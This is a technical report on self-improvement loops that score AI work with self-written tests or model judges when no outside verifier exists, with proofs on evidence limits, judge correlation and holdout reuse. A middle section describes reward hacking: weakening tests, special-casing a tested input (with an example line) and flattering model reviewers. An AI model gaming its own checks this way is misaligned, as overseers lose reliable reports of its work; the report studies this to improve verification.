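# Self-written tests and model judges as scores in self-improvement loops without an external verifier

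## How a loop scores itself when nothing outside can check the work

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes a change to a piece of work, scores the result, keeps or discards the change based on the score, and repeats. The method is older than today's language models. Automated machine learning used it in the 2010s to choose algorithms and settings, scoring candidates on data not used to train them.

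Language models have extended self-improvement loops to tasks that have no external check, including open-ended programming and writing research papers. In these tasks, the system often writes tests for its own code, or a language model grades the output. How reliable these scores are is an open research question. The same misunderstanding can affect both the work and its score, and a system that has to raise its score may do so without improving the work.

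### One turn of the loop

Every loop keeps a current version, called the incumbent. In each turn, the system produces a changed version, called the candidate, and some procedure gives it a selection score, which can be a number or a verdict. The candidate replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. Otherwise the loop discards it and tries another. Some loops also accept ties, and some use a fixed pass mark instead of comparing the two versions.

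*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a turn of the loop in detail. It is a case study of an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) that redesigns neural networks. The agent reads its log of earlier attempts, proposes a hypothesis that it can test by changing a single variable, and writes down its reasons. It edits the code, checks the computing budget, submits one training run and reads the main metric. If the metric beats the current champion, the agent commits the change to the project's history; otherwise it reverts the change. It never runs two experiments at once, since parallel changes would make it harder to tell which change caused which effect.

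A self-improvement loop can change code or text as well as a neural network. Autoresearch, a small public release by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave programmers a template for such loops, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* as modify, run, inspect and repeat. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left it running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain, according to Fortune (2026). Other loops edit an agent's code. Among the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues audited, one searches for better agent designs and another improves itself against a benchmark of real software repairs. In *APRES* (2026), one language model scores a paper on a list of criteria, a second model rewrites it, and the system carries the best-scoring version into the next round.

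Loops that change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, use scores to shift the model's behaviour rather than to keep or discard whole versions. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that, for coding models, a wrong solution that passes its tests earns a reward, so training reinforces the mistake. A loop over programs or texts has a cruder form of the same weakness, since a flawed candidate with an inflated score becomes the base for later ones.

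### Why an outside check is often missing

An external verifier is a check that the system did not write and cannot change. Some fields have one. For example, the proof assistant Lean checks formal proofs line by line and accepts or rejects them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new mathematical constructions, runs every program its model proposes through an evaluator.

Most research has no convenient outside check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined nine systems that close the whole research loop without a person. Seven only re-run their steps mechanically, and the only evidence for an eighth is its makers' own account. Only one had an outside check within the loop, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and the coders agreed less about autonomy than about simpler items such as released code, so the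 count is rough. Still, the pattern has an ordinary explanation. Wang and colleagues note that independent validation is slow and costly, and depends on people or laboratories that the loop does not control.

Software testers faced a purer form of this problem long before language models. Testing a program requires an input and some way to tell whether the output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) use the term "test oracle" for a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. For a program that calculates income tax, a computer can quickly generate a million taxpayers as test inputs, but working out what each one owes takes an expert or a second program that already calculates the tax correctly.

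Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some records. They compare it with a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in trivial cases. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle accepts some bad work (a false acceptance), and an incomplete one rejects some good work (a false rejection). In general, a real oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

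Testers can catch some errors without knowing the correct output. A crash is wrong under almost any reading of the task, and some errors break a known relation between outputs, such as the rule that sorting a list twice must give the same result as sorting it once. A full formal specification would let testers check much more, but most testers in industry do not have one. Their last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program should do, and such people are getting harder to find. Ma and Eisty (2026) note in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that people without programming expertise now rely on AI-written code that they cannot reliably check.

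The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot fully state what they want until a counterexample exposes an omission, and concludes that every verifier is a proxy for the intention behind a task. On that view, the oracle problem is a matter of degree, and even a benchmark's official tests only approximate what its makers intended. That seems right, but the difference between an approximation the system cannot change and one it wrote for itself still matters.

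### Two substitutes

The cheapest substitute is the self-written test, a test whose author is the system that also wrote the code. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, built a bare version of the arrangement. An agent learns to play Atari video games by writing a program, `policy.py`, that chooses the moves. Beside it sits `tests.py`, which returns a score between 0 and 1. In each of ten rounds the agent reads both files and the latest test results, then submits new versions of both. So the player and the instrument that measures it change together, and nothing in the agent's view shows how well the program plays under the hidden conditions that the researchers use for their own measurement. (They also tried a sealed audit, a small hidden comparison of candidate and incumbent that the agent can neither read nor edit.)

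Self-written tests can still be useful. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote tests before the code, then revised both based on the results. The method was tried on 455 function-writing tasks from real Python projects and scored with the projects' own tests, which were hidden from the agent. Using GPT-5-mini, it solved 78% of the tasks, against 61% for a standard coding agent with the same model. Writing a test forces a model to specify inputs, outputs and edge cases, and running it catches simple mistakes.

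A program can hardly test prose, so the usual substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades the output. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that turns a summary of an idea and a log of experiments into a finished paper. In the final step, a loop, a simulated peer review scores the draft and an agent revises it to address the criticisms. The system keeps the revision if the overall score rises, or if the overall score ties and the detailed scores do not fall on balance. At the first drop, it restores the earlier draft and stops.

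Designers can vary who judges and what the judge remembers. In *ARIS* (2026), an automated research system, the recommended reviewer comes from a different model family than the writer. By default, the loop ends when the reviewer's score passes 6 out of 10 and no critical comment remains open, or after four rounds. The reviewer may start afresh each round to guard against confirmation bias, or keep its earlier comments and check that the writer addressed them. These precautions make the judge less like the writer but do not supply a ground truth. The growing autonomy of systems such as the AI Scientist, which take a paper from idea to manuscript and can also review it, does not supply one either.

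### Four sources of a score

A loop can draw its selection score from four places, and the differences between them govern most of what can go wrong.

| Source of score | Who writes it | Does the system see it? | Can it change during the loop? | Mistakes it may share with the author of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden external test | People outside the loop | No; at most it learns the result | Not by the system's hand | Few, though the test can have gaps of its own |
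| Visible external test | People outside the loop | Yes, while working | Only if the system can write to the test files | Few at first; the work can come to fit the tested inputs alone |
| Self-written test | The system whose work it checks | Yes | Yes, in any round | Any misreading of the task, and any fault copied from the code |
| Model judge | A model, under instructions from the loop's designer | It sees scores and comments | Usually fixed, though some loops update the judge | Tastes and blind spots common to related models |

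The last column matters most. Wang and colleagues argue that when the producer and validator come from closely related training or prompting, their errors are correlated, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They judged that 15 of their 21 systems validate results only from inside the boundary they draw. That boundary includes benchmark feedback, which can be an external test as this report uses the term, so the figure overstates how many of the systems grade themselves in the strict sense.

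### A misreading that passes its own test

Shared error can arise without any trick, even in a few lines of code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave models a one-line request for a function that expands a range such as "3-6" into the inclusive list of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 got the end point right, but its function gave an obscure error on malformed inputs such as "1-2-3". If the request had left out the word "inclusive", a model might well have excluded the end point, as Python's built-in `range` does.

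```python
# Request: "a-b" stands for the whole numbers from a to b.

def parse_range(spec):
    a, b = spec.split("-")
    return list(range(int(a), int(b)))         # stops at b - 1

# Self-written test: same model, same reading
def test_own():
    assert parse_range("3-6") == [3, 4, 5]     # passes

# Hidden test: from the person who made the request
def test_hidden():
    assert parse_range("3-6") == [3, 4, 5, 6]  # fails
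```

The function and its test agree, but both are wrong because they share the same misreading. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the model would again expect `[1, 2]` from "1-3", and the function would return it. If a later candidate corrects the function by writing `int(b) + 1`, it fails the self-written test, and a loop that relies on that test discards the correct version and keeps the faulty one.

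Tests that treat a bug as correct behavior turn up in real projects. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. These exact shares may not carry over to real bugs. If anything, ordinary practice does worse, because the researchers counted tests that failed on the faulty code, while the usual tools repair or discard them, and only those tests could have exposed the fault.

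There the error came from the code, whereas in the range example it came from the request. Haeri and Ghelichi guard against the first kind of error by having the test writer work out expected results without seeing the code, since a tester who sees a bug tends to treat it as intended. Preventing the second kind takes more information about the task. In their experiment, a test writer given the specification in plain prose caught 27 of 30 bugs, while one that planned its tests in advance without the specification caught 2. They chose these small tasks because the requests hid edge cases, so the gap shows what a specification can add when the request leaves out details. The specification made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems.

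A failed test does not show whether the test or the code is wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test writing, includes a procedure for deciding what is at fault when a generated test fails. The test may be based on a misread sentence in the specification or require an incidental value, or the specification itself may be silent or misleading on the point. A loop with no outside information has to guess which of these is the cause.

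### Gaming and honest error

Reward hacking is raising the score without doing the task as intended. Three forms of it recur in self-scoring loops.

Test weakening means deleting, loosening or narrowing a test so that faulty work passes. *LiveFMBench* (2026), which examines how well models write formal specifications for programs, shows an example in C. The model weakened an assertion in the program, which is a condition that must hold. The researchers interpret the edit as an attempt to pass the evaluation.

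Special-casing means writing code to pass a particular test without changing the test. If the visible test for the range function used only "3-6", a model could add the line `if spec == "3-6": return [3, 4, 5, 6]` and leave the rest of the function broken. The function would then pass the visible test but fail a hidden test on "10-12".

Reviewer flattery is any change that raises a model reviewer's score without improving the work. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Agon*, encountered it while developing an automated research system. Reviewers built on several companies' models gave one draft high marks, but human readers immediately found its abstract absurd. It began "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted" and went straight to a stock contrast between what the work was and was not. Using models from different companies had not helped, presumably because they shared the same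 preferences. *PaperOrchestra* found similar preferences when it compared model judges with 11 human researchers. The models rewarded rigid formatting, such as paragraphs in an explicit problem, gap and solution pattern, while the humans preferred dense factual prose. *Review Arcade* (2026) tests the practice by repeatedly revising papers in response to a model's review and counting how many gain in score.

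None of these outcomes proves that a system set out to cheat. The Qwen Team distinguishes ordinary false acceptance, which arises passively from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official solution from the internet. The record of what the agent did is therefore more informative than the final score. Code that recognises one tested input has hardly any innocent explanation, but a loosened test often has one, because the test may have been wrong. Yu and colleagues let their agent change its tests for that reason, and it did better than a version whose tests stayed fixed after the first draft.

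Honest error may also be a larger problem than cheating. In most of the failures that Yu and colleagues recorded, the code passed the agent's own tests and failed the hidden ones. The agent spoiled correct code to satisfy a bad test, or dropped a good test to suit bad code, in less than a tenth. Guo and colleagues likewise stress that self-scores can climb while real performance falls, without any explicit cheating, because the agent tests itself on easier situations than it will face. Reviewer flattery is hard to classify as either error or cheating, since a writer that follows every comment in good faith can still end up with a paper that only a model would like.

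Locking the test files or watching for suspicious edits can stop an agent from tampering with its score. Neither measure would have caught the error in the range function, because the model misread the request and then did everything else properly. Only a person who read the request correctly, or a test based on the correct reading, could have corrected it.

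## Formal arguments about what a self-made score can show

The faulty range function passed its own test because the test contained the same mistake. Guo and colleagues state the general problem as an inequality. It covers any gate (a rule that accepts or rejects candidates) that uses only what the agent can see: test results, self-scores and the log of earlier rounds.

### The total variation bound

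Call a candidate good if it performs at least as well as the incumbent, and bad if it performs worse. Let P be the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is good, and Q the distribution when it is bad. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)] = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

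Here A ranges over sets of possible observations and x over single observations. The distance is 0 when good and bad candidates produce each observation equally often, and 1 when no observation could come from both.

The proof takes a few lines. A gate amounts to a choice of A, the set of observations on which it accepts. It rejects a good candidate with probability α = 1 − P(A), the false rejection rate, and accepts a bad one with probability β = Q(A), the false acceptance rate. Adding the two gives

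α + β = 1 − [P(A) − Q(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

because the bracket can never exceed the largest difference. A gate that sometimes tosses a coin is a mixture of gates of this kind, so its errors are an average of theirs and obey the same limit. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 21*, proves it this way and shows that the best possible gate reaches the limit exactly. That gate accepts whenever the evidence is likelier under P than under Q.

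A gate can make two errors, rejecting good candidates and accepting bad ones. At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8 however the gate uses the observations, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. A self-written test that good candidates pass 95% of the time and bad ones 75% of the time has this distance. A gate that accepts every pass rejects 5% of the good candidates and accepts 75% of the bad ones. A gate that accepts nothing has a higher total error, because it rejects all the good candidates.

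The bound is restrictive only when the distance is small, and the mathematics does not require it to be small. A self-written test that runs the code and catches crashes may separate good candidates from bad ones very well, and Guo and colleagues say explicitly that the bound does not make self-made evidence worthless. People have to measure how large the distance is for real tests and judges.

The proof also doesn't depend on the agent having written the tests. P and Q could describe results on a hidden benchmark instead, and the same limit would apply if that benchmark did not separate good candidates from bad ones. In one run that Guo and colleagues traced, the program that ranked higher in their sealed audit then performed worse in the final evaluation. An outside signal helps only as far as it makes it easier to identify the candidates that are better at the real task.

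The range example shows why the condition about direction matters. The faulty version passes the self-written test and the correct one fails it, so the distance is 1, and a gate that accepts whatever fails would make no errors. But nobody would build that gate without already knowing that the test was wrong. If anything, then, the bound understates the error of self-scoring loops, because choosing the best gate requires knowing P and Q. A loop without trusted labels can only assume that passing is a good sign, and when that assumption is false, the two error rates can add up to as much as 2.

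### Many decisions, and candidates that depend on the gate

A loop makes many decisions, and their risks add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyzes loops in which the total risk of accepting a harmful change must stay below a fixed limit. The longer the run, the less risk each decision is allowed, and the stronger the evidence the gate needs to accept a change. Suppose, for example, that the scores of good and bad candidates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and that each decision in a run of N is allowed a false acceptance rate of 1/N. The best gate then accepts about 9% of good candidates in a run of 100 decisions, but only about 0.33% in a run of 10,000. A sound verifier, such as a proof checker, never accepts a bad change, so it has no risk to divide among decisions, and the number of good changes it accepts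 grows in proportion to the length of the run.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) deals with candidates whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision about them. A program could run the gate on itself, then perform badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it. Any gate that always reaches a decision gets this program wrong. Therefore, no computable gate can both reject every non-improvement and accept every available improvement, and the result extends to randomised gates with bounded error.

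This theorem worries me less than its generality suggests, because an outside gate fails in the same way and working loops have time limits. If evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is known and finite, a gate can check everything and recover both guarantees. But those guarantees are about the bounded score, and whether that score measures the right thing is still open.

### What a pass is worth

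Someone who runs a loop usually wants to know how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct. Bayes' rule gives this probability from the test's error rates and the share of candidates that are correct. Suppose that half of 200 candidates are correct, and that the test passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90 correct and 10 wrong candidates pass, so an accepted candidate has a 90% chance of being correct.

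Now suppose that the same author writes both the code and the test, and misreads the task by overlooking one kind of input. Correct programs still pass 90% of the time, since they handle the inputs the author thought of. Wrong programs that fail only on the overlooked inputs now pass too, which raises the pass rate among wrong programs to 60%. Of the 150 programs that pass, 90 are correct, so a program that passes has a 60% chance of being correct. Inside the loop this looks like progress, because the share of candidates that pass has risen from 50% to 75%.

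The value of a pass also depends on how common correct candidates are. They may become rare late in a run, after the loop has found the easy improvements.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Chance that a pass is correct, if wrong ones pass 10% of the time | Chance that a pass is correct, if wrong ones pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 90% | 60% |
| One in ten | 50% | 14% |

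More tests from the same author do not fix this. About 56% of the wrong programs share the author's misreading and pass every test the author writes. The rest have a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, which brings the share of wrong programs that pass one test to 60%. After a second test, 81% of the correct programs have passed both, and so have 56% of the wrong ones. A program that passes both therefore has a 59% chance of being right, slightly lower than after one pass, because the second test rejected some correct programs and almost no additional wrong ones. Without the shared misreading, the chance after two passes would have been 99%.

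Model judges show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and some overstated it even more for models from their own provider. The paper proposes measuring each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

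### Why more judges help less than they seem to

A common response to an unreliable judge is to average the scores of several judges. If each score is the true quality of the work, plus a bias that all the judges share, plus noise specific to that judge, averaging reduces the noise because one judge's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. It does not reduce the shared bias, which is the same in every score.

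Some biases that judges share are harmless when a loop only compares a candidate with the incumbent. If every judge gave every paper an extra point, the difference between the two scores would stay the same, though the extra point would still distort a fixed pass mark such as the 6 out of 10 in *ARIS*. Biases that affect versions differently, such as a preference for a certain phrase or layout, cause problems because a loop can raise its score by catering to them.

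The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Suppose that each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² from the judges taken singly and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding judges shrinks the (1 − ρ)σ²/n term in the variance of their average score towards zero but leaves the ρσ² term unchanged. The average of n correlated judges therefore has the same variance as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

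*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The average correlation was 0.206. The bracket in the formula is then 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85, so the ten judges carry as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. A thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

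The stronger bank is still the better one. Its three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, against 63% for the small models, and their majority vote did better than any other bank in the comparison on that benchmark. The effective number of judges indicates how much to trust their agreement, but it is a poor guide to how good each verdict is. Ignoring it leads to false confidence. On panels of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, a significance test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a clear winner 79% of the time, while a test that counted each pair once found one 52% of the time.

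Polling one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 in juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model, and at 0.95 ten jurors are worth about 1.05 independent ones. In the same study, predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence missed by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that included the correlation ρ missed by less than 1. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not restore independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes, and its best single member beat the panel.

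Selection makes the remaining error matter more. A loop that generates eight equally good candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep the one whose score errs most in its favor. If a single judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.4 points on average. Averaging ten independent judges would cut that to 0.45, but averaging ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.206 would cut it only to 0.76. If the loop compares later candidates with that inflated score, it may reject a real but modest improvement.

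### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test avoids the shared misreading if its makers understood the task, but every result it returns reveals some information about its contents.

For example, an entrant could take a quiz of 100 yes-or-no questions, seeing the questions but not the answers and starting with random guesses. Each round, the entrant flips a different answer, learns only whether the score improved, and keeps the flip only if it did. After 100 rounds the score is perfect, but the entrant has no better chance than before on a 101st question. Most loops also hide the inputs, which slows this process. A candidate can still change how it treats some class of inputs, and the verdict shows whether the change improves the score on this particular sample.

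*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains when a holdout, or set of hidden data, stays reliable under repeated use. If a candidate is fixed before the hidden sample is drawn, there is some small probability q that its score on the sample is misleading, for instance more than five points from the truth. In a loop, the next candidate depends on the holdout's earlier answers. If those answers amount to k bits, they can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways, each leading to one particular candidate. The probability that the sample gives a misleading score for any of these candidates, including the one the loop actually produces, is at most 2ᵏ × q.

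The count explains why one-bit feedback is useful. With 5,000 hidden examples, the probability that a fixed candidate's score is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 3 in 100 billion, by Hoeffding's inequality. After 30 accept-or-reject answers, there are about a billion possible histories, and the error still stays below five points with at least 97% probability. After 36 answers, the bound on the probability of a larger error exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. If the test returned the exact score instead, each answer could take 5,001 values, and the bound would exceed 1 after three answers. Guo and colleagues return a single bit for this reason, and their agents mostly did worse when they also saw the audit's scores.

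Thirty answers is a short run, but counting the possible histories more carefully allows a longer one. Most answers in a long run are rejections, so the loop's history depends mostly on where the few acceptances fell. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, allow 50 queries and at most seven improvements on the running best. About 14 million histories can lead to a seventh improvement, compared with a million billion for 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 hidden examples, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, and all seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence.

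Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which limits how much an analyst learns about the hidden data. The analyst works on open training data and submits each result for checking. If the hidden score is close to the training score, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise the analyst receives the hidden score with random noise added, and this reply uses up part of a fixed budget. The answers stop when the budget runs out. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) adapts the counting argument to competition leaderboards, whose organisers had relied on rounding scores and limiting resubmissions with little theory to support either.

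In each round of a self-improvement loop, several candidates may compete, and a winning candidate is promoted to be the base for the next round. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count every possible history of promotions. If p promotions have occurred before round t, with K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had a promotion. Their method, REUSE, divides a total error allowance of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that could arise.

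The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be detected reliably. With 10,000 hidden examples, eight candidates per round, and systems that differ on a tenth of the examples, the smallest improvement that the method reliably detects is, by their formula, about 1.2 points in the first round and about 2.7 points in round 100 after three promotions. They show that some such rise is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules.

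One test of REUSE used loops in which a small language model tuned a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds. A rule that promoted the candidate with the largest gain on 2,000 reused examples made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, about a fifth of all its promotions. REUSE made none. The final systems were still almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, perhaps because each false promotion did little damage and later rounds made up for it.

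Results in practice are often better than the worst case in other ways too. Bertran and colleagues ran agents on eight machine-learning tasks and found that scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on untouched data. Agents that received only one bit of feedback matched or slightly beat agents that saw full scores. The researchers attribute this to successful strategies usually being short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room to encode quirks of a sample. The protection disappeared when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

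Self-written tests normally come close to that last condition. The system can read every case and expected answer, so there is no limited number of bits to count, and the holdout argument offers no protection. A model judge falls between a holdout and a self-written test. The writer may see only the judge's scores and comments, but the judge's biases are not sampling error, so a fresh set of papers does not remove them. If the judge also changes during the run, its mistakes change too.

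The guarantees for hidden tests also assume that the hidden examples are a fair sample of the task people care about. They establish only that a gain on the sample is a gain on whatever the sample was drawn from. *The Verification Horizon* describes how models, as they improve, find ways to satisfy a fixed check that its makers did not foresee. Counting answers does not prevent this. The Qwen Team proposes rebuilding the check continually as the model advances, which means ongoing work for people outside the loop.

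## How often model-written tests and model judges agree with trusted verdicts

Whether a self-made score can guide a loop depends on how well it separates good work from bad. To measure this, researchers collect work of known quality, have a model write a test for it or judge it directly, and count how often the result matches the trusted verdict.

Agreement on a fixed sample is usually an upper bound on how well the same score will agree with trusted verdicts inside a loop, because a loop selects for work that scores well, including work the score wrongly accepts. If a test passes one wrong program in fifty, a loop that keeps trying until something passes will eventually accept such a program. On a task the system cannot solve, everything the loop accepts will be wrong.

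### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead. If 80 of 100 attempts are wrong, a test that rejects everything matches the trusted verdict 80% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, p_V is the share that the test passes, and p_L is the share that the trusted verdict passes. p_e is the share on which the two would be expected to match if the test's passes were assigned at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

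In the earlier example, a test passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and half of the programs are correct. Its verdicts match the trusted ones 90% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.8. If a shared misreading raises the pass rate of wrong programs to 60%, kappa falls to 0.3. Kappa also depends on the share of programs that are correct. If only one in ten is correct, the original test still matches 90% of the time, but about 76% agreement is expected by chance, so kappa is 0.59. Kappas from benchmarks with different shares of correct work are therefore hard to compare directly.

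### Verifiers written before any attempt exists

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent can write a verifier for a task. The agent receives the task description and the starting state of the environment, but no reference solution, official test or label. It writes the verifier before anyone has attempted the task, so it cannot copy a bug from the code it will judge, though it can still misread the task.

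The verifier later runs on the evidence an attempt leaves behind. For a customer-service task, that evidence is the conversation and the database before and after it. For a software repair, it is the patched code, and for command-line work, it is the final state of the files.

The researchers compared the resulting verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. Official verifiers have defects too, so the researchers screened each task using attempts whose correct verdict they knew in advance, such as the reference solution, an empty attempt and damaged versions of the reference. The official verifier had to accept the reference, pass some attempts and fail others, and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. Deleting one of its checks also had to change the verdict on at least one attempt, which showed that the attempts tested that check. When a verdict differed from the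 intended one, a person decided which was wrong, and the researchers dropped attempts that the official verifier had misjudged. They applied the full screening to the customer-service and software tasks, but skipped the deletion test and repeated runs for the command-line and science tasks. The screening left 268 tasks with 1,009 attempts.

In the main comparison, GLM-5.2 wrote all the verifiers, but the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, varied. Seven harnesses, including Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, received only a description of the file to produce. The table gives kappa, counting missing verdicts as wrong.

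| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Seven plain harnesses, lowest to highest | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command line | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas is OpenCode, one of the seven harnesses, with three additions. A header lists the evidence the verifier will have and forbids inventing criteria for anything else. A library of 19,603 rules supplies obligations a task leaves unstated, such as an airline's baggage allowance. Nine authoring principles are meant to keep checks from being too lenient or too strict. For example, checks should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. The principles mattered most. Without them, kappa on the customer-service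 tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56, because the agent used the extra information to write more checks, which rejected more correct work.

The differences among plain harnesses are better supported than Veritas's lead over the best of them. On the customer-service tasks, two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083, more than the 0.06 gap between Claude Code and Veritas. The researchers also designed their additions on the customer-service and software tasks, so the fairer test is the two lower rows of the table, which they added after freezing the design. With GPT-5.6-sol in place of GLM-5.2, OpenAI's own Codex CLI did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

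Part of the low agreement on command-line tasks comes from verifiers that never ran. A harness called pi wrote the most accurate verifiers for these tasks, with a kappa of 0.67 on the attempts they judged. But 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict, and its kappa over all attempts is 0.05. These failures would do limited harm in a loop, since a designer can see when a verdict is missing.

Most errors among the verdicts returned were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas left only 7 attempts without a verdict but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. It rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the truncated or corrupted ones. For the total variation bound, this gives a false rejection rate of about 0.55 and a false acceptance rate on damaged work of about 0.11. They sum to 0.66, compared with 1 for a coin toss. A loop with this gate would discard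 more than half of its correct candidates. If half of all its candidates were correct, about four in five of those it kept would be correct.

A model-written verifier can reject a correct answer when the model builds its own guess into the test, as happened on one Terminal-Bench task. The task is to find which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. Qwen Code, running Qwen3.7-Plus, and Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.5 Flash, each wrote a verifier containing a guessed answer, and both verifiers rejected the reference solution. With the same two models, Veritas produced verifiers that checked the format and required every position in the answer to hold cysteine, the amino acid common to all the worked examples. Those verifiers accepted the reference solution and rejected all six wrong attempts.

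However, the wrong attempts in that task had missing or damaged answer files. A well-formatted file listing the wrong cysteines would have passed, and a loop readily produces answers like that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones, and they have not yet tried their verifiers inside a loop.

Results are more encouraging on tasks where the verifier can create its own test cases with known answers, without an outside source. In one science task, the solver writes a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points and required the program to find each one. The placeholder failed at the first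 point.

### Self-written tests on easy and hard problems

False rejection does the most damage when the work is already good. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solve programming problems, write ten tests for each problem, and repair any program that failed. GPT-4o's tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, had a valid input 98% of the time and the right expected output 90% of the time. With ten tests per problem, though, only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct, and one wrong expected output is enough to fail a correct program. For the other three models, between 45% and 57% of test suites were entirely correct.

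Most first drafts on HumanEval were correct, so when a program failed a model-written test, the test was usually wrong, and the models then broke correct programs to pass it. On strict hidden tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89% of the problems at first. After two rounds of repair based on the details of failures on its own tests, it solved 79%. With the benchmark's tests as feedback, it solved 94.5%.

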